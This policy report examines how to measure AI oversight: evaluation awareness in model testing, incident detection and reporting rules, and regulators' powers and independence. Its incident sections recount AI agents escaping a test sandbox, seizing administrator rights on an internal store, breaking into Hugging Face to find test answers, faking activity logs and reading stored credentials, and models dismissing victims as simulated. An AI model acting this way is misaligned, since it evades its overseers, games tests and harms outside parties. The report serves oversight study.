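Other measures of what people loosely call "evaluation awareness" give very different figures.

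| Model and setting | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 in a UK AISI sabotage test | 0% | runs in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test |
| Mythos 5, asked to tell real records from imitations | 84% | correct answers, where guessing would give 50% |
| Mythos 5.2 in one UK AISI test | 96% | runs in which the model considered whether it was being evaluated |
| Mythos 5.2 in Anthropic's behaviour audit | 43% | records in which a judge linked internal signs of awareness to a choice the model made |

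The first two rows come from the same round of testing in June. UK AISI had developed new ways to make its scenarios realistic, and Mythos 5 never mentioned in the main test that it might be being tested. But when the testers asked it directly, it could usually tell a record of real use from an artificial copy. The fact that a model doesn't mention being tested is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't recognised the test.

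Of these figures, only the 43% concerns an effect on behaviour. However, cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This matters because a model that behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test would be just as safe if it recognised every test.

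Suppose a tester runs a model 100 times and it behaves well every time, but in 96 of the runs it considers whether it is being tested. Only the other four runs show how it behaves when it doesn't consider this. A model that misbehaved in half of such runs would still have a 1 in 16 chance of behaving well in all four. More runs would help only if some were convincing enough that the model didn't consider whether it was being tested.

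Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking in UK AISI's cyber tests were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for believing so. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it would say that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A failure can therefore still be informative when the model suspects a test, but a pass is weaker evidence than it used to be, however skilled the tester. An institution that reports a pass should also report the share of runs in which the model raised the possibility of a test, and any difference in behaviour between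 those runs and the rest.

### Voluntary access and the choice of tester

UK AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and companies also work with CAISI, the American centre, voluntarily. CAISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CIO Dive. An agreement shows only that a company was willing to cooperate when it signed. UK AISI had tested several of Anthropic's models before the company withheld Mythos 5.1 from it.

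In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute regained access after 17 days. It kept the same experts, computers and test suite throughout, so no measure of its facilities would have changed, even though its ability to test the newest models before release was in doubt. A law could remove the institute's dependence on voluntary access, but as of August the British government had not committed to one, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

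A tester that needs a company's goodwill to test its next model also has a reason to be lenient with the current one. UK AISI's published attacks on Fable suggest that it has not been especially lenient, but outsiders cannot see what a tester chose to leave out.

The best argument for government testing is that some of the relevant knowledge is secret. State evaluators can use classified information about weapons or hostile hackers, as the AI Security Institute pointed out in 2024. They do not sell AI models, but they may have other interests, such as keeping good relations with a domestic industry or making foreign models look weak. A government that must decide whether to restrict a model also benefits from having its own staff examine it.

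Developers have the deepest access to a model, the most computing power and the best knowledge of how the model was trained. They can test it every week during development, when faults are easiest to fix, and no outside institution could replace that work. But they have a commercial interest in the result, and others often cannot repeat their tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the research laboratory Simula, found that some of Anthropic's headline results depended on internal methods, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. It noted that such practices are common across the industry. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation* argues for combining companies' experience of building and running AI systems with governments' expertise in national security.

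Independent auditors could avoid some of the pressures on both. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that outside evaluators work inside a developer and check specific safety claims, such as the claim that its monitors cover every place it uses its own AI agents. Apollo Research, the organisation behind the proposal, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Embedded evaluators would see much more than testers who get a finished model for a few days. But they would depend on the developer for desks, access and possibly fees, so the contract would need to protect their independence, including their right to publish unwelcome results.

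Private auditors also vary in quality, and a company could pick a lenient one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI could help set requirements for testing firms and that Britain's national accreditation body could certify those that meet them. If certification required only a secure laboratory and qualified staff, a firm could pass without ever having found a fault. A blind test with planted faults would make that much harder.

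## How is the capacity to detect and respond to AI incidents measured?

Detecting and responding to AI incidents is easier to measure than most parts of oversight because each step leaves a date in somebody's records. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems when the agents escaped from their closed test environment. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. The two companies then had to notice what was happening, judge how serious it was and stop it, and governments had to find out about it.

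### From event to review

An incident starts with an event, such as an agent reaching the internet when it should not. The response then goes through six stages, which often overlap.

| Stage | What happens | One measure |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | someone recognises that something is wrong | time from the start of the event to its detection |
| Report | those who found the problem tell those who need to know | time from detection to the first report to the responsible authority |
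| Triage | responders judge how serious it is and who should handle it | share of serious incidents that responders first rated as minor |
| Containment | responders stop the harmful activity | time from detection to the end of that activity |
| Recovery | staff repair the systems and restart them | share of restarts after which the problem returns |
| Review | investigators find the causes and recommend changes | share of recommended changes finished on time |

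Average detection time covers only the incidents an organisation detects, so one that misses half its incidents can still have an excellent average. The average can also get worse when the organisation searches more thoroughly, because it may find old incidents that went unnoticed for months. After the July intrusion, for example, OpenAI searched its records and found that agents had been writing unexpected files to one of its internal systems since 20 April, three months before the alert that led it to the intrusion.

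A fast containment time can be misleading too, because the quickest way to stop one agent may be to switch off everything. Japan's AI Safety Institute proposes judging incident response by observability and controllability, or whether responders can see what a system is doing and contain it. Without these, an organisation may not know how far an incident has spread and may suspend far more than it needs to. A record of containment should therefore include how much responders shut down.

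### Who has to report, and how soon

Governments get most of their information about AI incidents from developers. California, New York and the European Union require developers to report these incidents.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | frontier developers | frontier developers | providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
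| What counts | "critical safety incidents" | the same definition | "serious incidents", such as deaths, major damage and serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | a new office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
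| Number of reports | no published count | none yet, as the duty starts on 1 January 2027 | no published count |

The Code of Practice is voluntary, but it turns the Act's vague deadline into specific ones. A company that signs it has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

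All these deadlines run from the time the developer learns of the incident. Under SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers it. A company that takes six months to notice an incident and then reports it in 14 days has complied. The share of reports that arrive on time therefore does not reflect how long developers take to notice incidents, which is often the longest delay.

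OpenAI's case shows that the reporting deadlines may be easy to meet even when a developer is slow to discover an incident. OpenAI took more than a week to find out what its agents had done. It linked the Hugging Face intrusion to them on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July. If all three sets of rules had applied, it would have had until 23 July to report in New York, 25 July under the Code's five-day limit and 4 August in California.

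A Californian report also contains too little information to show how long the developer took to discover an incident. It must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It need not give the date the developer discovered the incident. Officials can work out how long the incident took to reach them, but not how much of that time passed before the developer knew about it and how much the developer spent preparing the report.

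### The incident that did not count

Officials who administer SB 53 said the law did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires that a model use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

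In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the intrusion might meet some of these conditions but doubted that it met them all. They could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation, which found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. This finding makes the case for deception much stronger but does not settle whether the incident demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI had chosen to allow the investigation, and the finding came more than two weeks after the hearing.

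Arnold and Llerena argue that a developer should not have to establish deception or catastrophic risk before a report is due, because the purpose of a report is to give officials the information they need to judge an incident. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in areas such as cyberattacks, or reveal a failure of safety or security. This would produce more reports, some of them about trivial matters, but the reports would be short and easy to write.

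The emergency office replied that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This describes the law fairly but is less convincing as a defence of the threshold, since few cybersecurity incidents involve a company's own models escaping its control. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

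European politicians also learned of the intrusion "from a corporate blog", as Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, told The Next Web. The AI Office may still have received a confidential report, and it could not yet enforce the rules when the intrusion took place. But legislators could not tell from public information whether the European reporting system had worked.

### What a count of reports means

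The first figures will come from California, where the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, starting on 1 January 2027. The summary's entry in a state register, the office's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the due dates but no report filed so far. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot count them in the meantime.

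A total of zero in the summary could mean that no critical safety incidents took place, that developers failed to notice them, that the definition excluded them, or that developers broke the law by not reporting them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

A rising total is just as hard to interpret. The number of reports equals the number of incidents times the share that developers detect times the share of detected incidents that they report. In a hypothetical first year, there are 100 incidents, and developers detect 30% of them and report two-thirds of those, producing 20 reports. The next year there are 80 incidents, but developers detect 75% and report 80% of those, producing 48 reports. Reports have more than doubled even though incidents have fallen by a fifth.

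Something similar may have happened in the second half of 2026. After the Hugging Face intrusion became public, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed further cases of agents acting without authorisation. By 30 September OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Disclosures rose sharply after July, but at least one incident, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website, took place in May and came to light only in September. Part of the rise must therefore come from companies and journalists searching for older cases. The agents were also becoming more capable, so some of it may be a real increase in harm, but counting disclosures cannot separate the two causes.

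Incident records would be more useful for measuring detection if they included when each incident happened, when it was reported, how severe it was and who found it. If developers find more of their own incidents, and find them earlier, while the number of severe ones stays the same, detection is probably improving. A large number of minor reports from developers is not very reassuring if outsiders find the severe incidents. Existing databases of AI incidents rely heavily on the press, so their totals partly depend on what journalists find interesting. Carnegie Mellon University (2026), in a presentation to a NIST workshop, suggests a mandatory repository of validated reports from the organisations involved, under federal oversight.

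### Near misses

Severe incidents may be too rare to show whether an institution is improving. If one happens every three years, it takes a decade to see a trend. Near misses are more common and often have the same causes, so they provide more evidence sooner and with much less harm.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, defines a control incident as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's controls. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one.

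Before July, OpenAI had a near miss and two events that were probably control incidents in the agencies' terms. The near miss was on 8 May, when an agent given the impossible task of completing a spreadsheet from files it could not reach tried and failed to get internet access through Artifactory, an internal software store. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded by a similar method, after exchanging tips in files they left for one another in the same store. On 26 June, agents took over the store by giving themselves administrator rights. None of these events injured anyone, so they would have fallen outside the harm-based categories of SB 53.

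A reporting system that included near misses could have drawn attention to the weakness two months before the intrusion. The report could also have been lost among hundreds of trivial ones, and developers might report fewer near misses if they feared lawsuits. Confidentiality would reduce that fear and a simple form would make reporting less work, but someone would still have to pick out the important reports.

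### SIM3, a maturity model for emergency teams

Cybersecurity and public health have each developed a way to assess incident response that AI overseers could borrow. In cybersecurity, assessors use the Security Incident Management Maturity Model (SIM3) to evaluate computer emergency teams, which handle cyberattacks for a company, industry or country.

SIM3 has about 45 parameters, grouped under organisation, people, tools and processes. An assessor gives each a level from 0 to 4. One of the parameters covers how the team escalates an incident to senior management, and for an AI company it would work like this:

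- **Level 0:** nobody has thought about when to alert senior managers.
- **Level 1:** experienced staff know whom to call, but nobody has written it down.
- **Level 2:** a written procedure exists, without formal approval.
- **Level 3:** the head of the team has approved the procedure.
- **Level 4:** someone above the head of the team regularly checks it.

The assessment gives each parameter a separate level. A body that certifies teams can set a minimum for each one, so excellent software cannot make up for a missing escalation procedure. This is an advantage over the weighted averages in many national indexes.

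However, SIM3's levels mostly describe how formal a procedure is. A team could have an approved and audited rule for alerting senior managers and still fail to recognise an incident that called for it. SIM3 is useful for finding gaps before an incident, but it cannot show how long the team would take to respond.

### 7-1-7, a target for disease outbreaks

In 2021, Tom Frieden, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and colleagues proposed the 7-1-7 target for how quickly countries detect and respond to outbreaks. A country should detect a suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the public health authorities within one day of detection, and complete the first response within seven more days. The first response is a defined list of actions, such as confirming the disease in a laboratory and setting up treatment and infection control.

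After each outbreak, officials fill in the dates and calculate the three intervals. When they miss a target, they look for the cause, such as a clinic that did not recognise the disease or a laboratory that had run out of supplies. Over many outbreaks, the share that meets all three targets measures how well the whole system performs.

The method improves on most measures of oversight by using real events and by treating a delay at any stage as a failure. But it depends on agreed dates, and the start date is often the hardest to establish. The start of an outbreak, or of an incident involving AI agents, usually becomes clear only in retrospect.

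### Three clocks for the Hugging Face intrusion

The dates in the table below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Detection time runs from 11 July, when the agents first took confidential data out of Hugging Face's production systems.

| Clock | Start | End | Time taken | Within 7-1-7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection by Hugging Face | 11 July | between 13 and 16 July; exact time not in its disclosure | 2 to 5 days | yes |
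| Detection by OpenAI | 11 July | 19 July | 8 days | no |
| OpenAI tells Hugging Face | 19 July | 20 July | 1 day | yes |
| OpenAI tells the public | 19 July | 21 July | 2 days | no |
| OpenAI tells a government | 19 July | no date in OpenAI's account of its response | unknown | unknown |
| OpenAI completes its first response | 20 July | 23, 25 or 29 July | 3, 5 or 9 days | depends on the end date |

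Hugging Face announced on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", after the attackers had moved through its systems over a weekend. It had closed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines and told law enforcement, but it did not know whose agents were responsible. The broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

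OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. The alert on 19 July came from OpenAI's monitoring of unusual activity inside its research systems. OpenAI says the activity that triggered the alert was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken longer to realise what they had done. It might also have learned of the attack from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

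The strict version of the notification clock cannot be scored. In 7-1-7 the notice goes to a public authority, which here would most closely correspond to a government. Telling the victim matters more for limiting the damage, and OpenAI did that within about a day of the alert.

Whether the response met its target depends on what "complete" means. OpenAI began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours after the alert. By 23 July it had reported that all work with this family of models was shut down, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. A company that can choose the end date afterwards can usually meet its target, so an overseer would need to define the required actions in advance, as public health officials do.

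The start date matters even more. OpenAI's detection time is 11 and a half days if counted from 8 July, when the agents regained internet access. If counted from 26 May, when agents first got out through Artifactory, it is almost zero, because an internal team noticed the unauthorised access at around that time. But in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board the agents had built, so the organisation had not yet understood the problem its team had noticed.

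Monitoring gave OpenAI two more chances to stop the agents. On 27 June, the day after the agents took over Artifactory, a security tool flagged them scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to a cyber test, and the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, brought up a rebuilt version within hours and let cyber testing resume on 7 July. The agents were on the internet again soon after midnight UTC on 8 July.

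OpenAI's failures on those occasions were in triage in June and recovery in July, and some measures of speed would miss both. OpenAI would score well on time to first alert, which came the day after the takeover, and on time to restart, since testing resumed two days after responders took Artifactory offline. But the first alert was about the scanning, and responders did not find the takeover itself until 5 July, nine days after it happened. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it is now writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate.

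A seven-day target is also far too long for this kind of incident. On 11 and 12 July, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. The intrusion was over by 13 July, so OpenAI could have met the seven-day target and still detected it only afterward. On 19 July, in the hours between the alert and the first shutdowns, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys in OpenAI's own systems. Targets for AI agents would have to be in hours or minutes. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

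Almost everything known about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI, which was slow to release it. By 29 July the company had answered Hugging Face's detailed report with only seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). METR and Redwood Research had access to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which ended six days before the alert. They also agreed not to examine how effectively OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. No independent party has publicly checked the later dates. California's attorney general opened an investigation, served a subpoena and then sued OpenAI in November over its alleged lack of safeguards, and may obtain more of those dates (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

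### The US agencies' ten practices

The October document by NIST's CAISSI, the NSA and CISA sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. build technical controls; 2. get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. monitor for unexpected activity; 4. check and secure the monitors |
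| Respond | 5. collect, keep and analyse evidence; 6. limit and shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
| Report | 8. coordinate with affected parties; 9. notify government; 10. share information publicly |

Several of the practices address weaknesses that the July intrusion exposed. The advice on technical controls includes restricting agents to an approved list of network addresses, letting them communicate only through intended channels, and assuming that they will often find and exploit mistakes in the security settings. Developers should also give outsiders a way to report incidents to them, which might have put OpenAI and Hugging Face in contact sooner. Practice 7 addresses the mistake OpenAI made when it restarted its tests on 7 July.

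A score out of ten based on the list would, like other checklists, show only whether each practice exists. A way to shut down agents would count the same whether it took ten minutes or ten hours to work. An overseer would need a result for each practice, such as the time from an alert to the end of the activity, or the share of planted test behaviours that the monitors catch. The agencies also recommend drills, which would produce some of these results before a real incident occurs.

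There is no common scale of severity yet. The agencies tell organisations to set their own criteria and leave severity scores for future work. Without a shared scale, one company may log as minor what another treats as an emergency, and comparing their figures will mean little. Responsibilities also need to be clarified. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 400 people in May, two months before the intrusion. NIST's plans since then include updating its general guidelines on cyber incidents and clarifying what developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users should each do.

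### Deciding which reports matter

Governments that lower their reporting thresholds will have many more reports to sort. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats this triage as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It advises the state to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which will sort the reports.

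SB 53 settles only the first part of the question. The office must review every report from a developer but may choose whether to review reports from the public. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it gives priority to the companies' accounts, and in the July case the first public warning came from the victim.

Measuring triage takes two figures, the share of serious incidents that staff investigate and the share of investigations that concern a serious incident. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an office receives 200 reports in a year, of which ten later turn out to be serious. Its staff investigate 40 reports, including nine of the ten serious ones. They have caught 90% of the serious incidents, but only about 23% of their investigations concerned one. If they had investigated only 12 reports and found six serious incidents, half of their investigations would have concerned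 one, but they would have missed four serious incidents instead of one. An office with few investigators will be tempted to prefer the second result because it wastes less of their time. Whether that is sensible depends on the consequences of missing an incident, which can be severe, as the decision on 27 June to let the test continue shows.

To calculate either figure, the office has to check a random sample of the reports it set aside. Otherwise it will learn about its mistakes only when an incident it dismissed gets worse.

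## How can the power and independence to act be measured?

Once an office has picked out the serious reports, it needs the authority to require a developer to make changes. It also needs enough independence to use that authority when a minister or a company objects. An overseer can have one without the other. A testing laboratory may be free of political control but have no power over anyone, and a ministry may have the power to ban a product but use it only when that suits the government.

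### Who can order what

The table lists five powers, roughly in order of how much they interfere with a developer.

| Power | EU AI Office | UK AISI | CAISSI | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | yes (Article 91) | no | no | incident reports and risk assessments; the attorney general can also issue subpoenas |
| Demand access to a model | yes (Article 92) | no | no | not under SB 53 |
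| Require a fix | yes (Article 93) | no | no | only through a court |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | yes (Article 93) | no | no | only through a court |
| Impose a fine | yes (Article 101) | no | no | only through a court; up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 |

The two testing institutes rely on agreements with developers. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House had not published it. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, but only the attorney general can sue over a breach of SB 53.

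The EU's powers under the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission holds these powers and exercises them through the AI Office. When it requests information, it must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to *Article 91*, a page of the Commission's online guide to the Act.

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for a model's source code and weights, and for any level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the testers were doing.

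*Article 93* allows the European Commission to request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, so a developer that delays the evaluation may also delay those measures.

A developer that refuses a request can be fined. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine for breaking the Act's rules, withholding information or giving misleading information, denying access to a model, and ignoring a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher amount when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

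Fining a developer takes time. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The procedural rules let the Commission act faster if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. It can then order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings.

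An institution can bring about changes without legal power, so counting its legal powers is an incomplete measure. Such a count would give the EU AI Office five and UK AISI none, yet OpenAI fixed the specific attacks that UK AISI found on GPT-5.6, though the institute could not have forced it to. Legal power matters most when a developer refuses to cooperate, as Anthropic did when it declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. The count also depends on what is treated as part of the institution. CAISSI cannot order a withdrawal, but its parent department, Commerce, used export controls to force one in June 2026.

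### Independence on paper

Political scientists separate a regulator's formal independence, which comes from its legal rules, from its independence in practice. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi, 2005) scored formal independence in 17 Western European countries and seven fields of regulation, from telecommunications to food safety. The index runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to five parts: the status of the agency's head, the status of its board, its relationship with government and parliament, its finances and organisation, and its regulatory powers.

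Each part consists of questions whose answers have fixed scores. For example, on the question about its obligations to the government, an agency gets 0.67 if it only has to send an annual report for information, and 0 if it is fully accountable to the government. The table below applies the questions about the agency's head to an invented regulator and, roughly, to CAISSI, whose director appears to have no fixed term or protection from dismissal.

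| Question | Invented regulator | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| How long is the term? | six years: 0.80 | none, or as long as the appointer likes: 0 to 0.20 |
| Who appoints the head? | the whole government: 0.25 | one minister: 0 |
| Can the head be dismissed? | only for reasons unrelated to policy: 0.67 | at will, or no specific rule: 0 to 0.33 |
| Can the head hold other government posts? | no: 1 | yes: 0 |
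| Is the appointment renewable? | once: 0.50 | no known limit: 0 |
| Must the head be independent? | yes: 1 | no known rule: 0 |
| **Average** | **0.70** | **0 to 0.09** |

CAISI would score little better on the rest of the index, since the government funds it and it has no regulatory powers. Gilardi's 106 cases averaged 0.41, and the highest score was 0.83. About a fifth scored 0 because a ministry regulated the field directly, and CAISI's position inside the Commerce Department is similar.

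The index measures only independence from politicians. On budget source, a regulator gets full marks if the industry funds it through fees and none if the government pays. Fees protect an agency from budget fights, but an AI regulator funded by three or four developers might find it hard to upset any of them.

Another criticism of such indexes, made by Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, is that they treat an agency's powers as part of its independence. On Gilardi's scale, a purely advisory body with perfect legal protection could not score above 0.80, because it would get no points for regulatory powers. Assessments of AI overseers should therefore score power and protection separately, to show which one an overseer lacks.

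### Independence in practice

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, looked for signs of political control in the careers of 321 heads of 87 Western European agencies. They calculated two figures for each agency:

- **Vulnerability** is the share of changes of government that a change of agency head followed within six months. If this happened after one change of government in five, the score is 0.20.
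- **Turnover** is one divided by the average number of years that heads stay. If they stay for four years on average, the score is 0.25.

Vulnerability averaged 0.09. Turnover averaged 0.19, which corresponds to a little over five years in the job. Hanretty and Koop combined the two into a single measure of independence in practice.

Both figures are proxies. Some heads leave for a better job, and a head who stays for 15 years may be obedient. To check for obedience, Hanretty and Koop looked at the 26 heads who had served for at least 12 years. Eighteen of them ran agencies with a vulnerability of zero, and the careers of the other eight did not suggest obedience. The head of Sweden's environmental agency, for example, successfully opposed the government's plan to dam a river. The careers are more convincing evidence than the zero scores, because a head who pleased every government would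 also keep the job.

The correlation between regulators' formal independence and their independence in practice was only 0.03. But when Hanretty and Koop controlled for other differences between countries, such as the strength of the rule of law, formal independence had a statistically significant effect, which they call "only modest". An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence raised independence in practice by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A similar increase in the rule of law, about the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, had more than twice the effect. The raw correlation may be so low because countries whose politicians leave regulators alone anyway see less need to guarantee their independence in law.

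Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, found that formal independence explained only 5% of the variation in independence in practice across 16 regulators. Their indicators of independence in practice included how often a regulator has contact with politicians and how much politicians influence its budget. With so few regulators, the estimate is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with either no relationship or a strong one.

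Strong legal protection may make agencies more independent on average, but it is a poor guide to how independent any particular agency is. Germany's financial regulator seemed more independent in practice than on paper, while the Dutch telecoms regulator had strong legal protection and little independence in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti also measure independence from the regulated companies, partly by how often people move between the regulator and the industry. This matters for AI testing because many of the best specialists have worked for a developer.

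### CAISSI's publications and reporting line

CAISSI had little formal independence in 2026, so the events of that year are better evidence of its independence than its legal status. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that a new director was removed in April after four days. Hanretty and Koop's turnover figure would reflect this removal, but their vulnerability figure would not, because the government had not changed. Neither figure would reflect the two other events that raised doubts about the centre's independence, a halt to its publications and a new reporting line.

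On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security, directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of advanced models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, The Wall Street Journal reported a week later, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had directed the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order.

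Ted Budd, a Republican senator, responded in a letter dated 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the administration's security aims but argued that openly published findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let the centre continue its work and "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published".

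CAISSI seems to have stopped publishing its evaluations of models. ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but that is slightly overstated, since the centre was one of the three agencies behind October's guidance on AI incidents.

Some secrecy can be justified, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. But this is a stronger reason to withhold the details than to withhold every result. The halt also removed one of CAISSI's few ways to put pressure on a developer, since it cannot fine anyone or order a recall. Outsiders can no longer use the number of published evaluations to judge how much testing the centre does, because that number would stay at zero even if the centre tested twice as many models as before.

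Budd addressed the letter to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to a report by The Information, summarised by Reuters in October, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. The three senior CAISSI officials whom the administration planned to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to two former officials cited by ABC News, CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal arrangement does not change the centre's legal position, so its score on Gilardi's index would stay the same.

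Critics told ABC News they feared that politics could influence decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both may be right. In an invented example, CAISSI finds ten serious problems a year. Outside White House control, it reports all ten and officials act on two. Under White House control, it drops four that would embarrass a favoured company and reports the other six, and officials act on three. Officials then act on more problems, but outsiders can no longer take the absence of a warning as a sign that a model is safe.

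An auditor with access to the files could compare the evaluators' drafts with the final reports to see whether anyone had removed or softened findings, especially those about American companies. The auditor could also check what share of recommendations officials acted on, and how quickly, to see whether the centre had gained influence. Without such an audit, the halt to publications is reasonably good evidence that the centre lost independence, while a gain in influence remains possible.

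### Powers that nobody uses

A count of zero withdrawals doesn't show whether the European Commission is able to order one. Developers may be behaving well because they fear a withdrawal, or the Commission may lack the evidence, staff or political support to order one.

Deterrence depends on how likely a developer thinks a penalty is. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion could save €50 million by skipping a safety measure. The maximum fine of €300 million would outweigh that saving only if the company thought its chance of having to pay it was more than one in six. Fear of bad publicity or of losing access to the European market may also make the company more cautious. But a company that has never seen the Commission use its powers may well put the chance of a fine below one in six.

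The AI Office prefers to discuss safety practices with developers in "technical compliance dialogues" and does not intend to use its formal powers routinely, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It may use those powers when dialogue is not enough, so few formal orders could mean that the dialogues are working.

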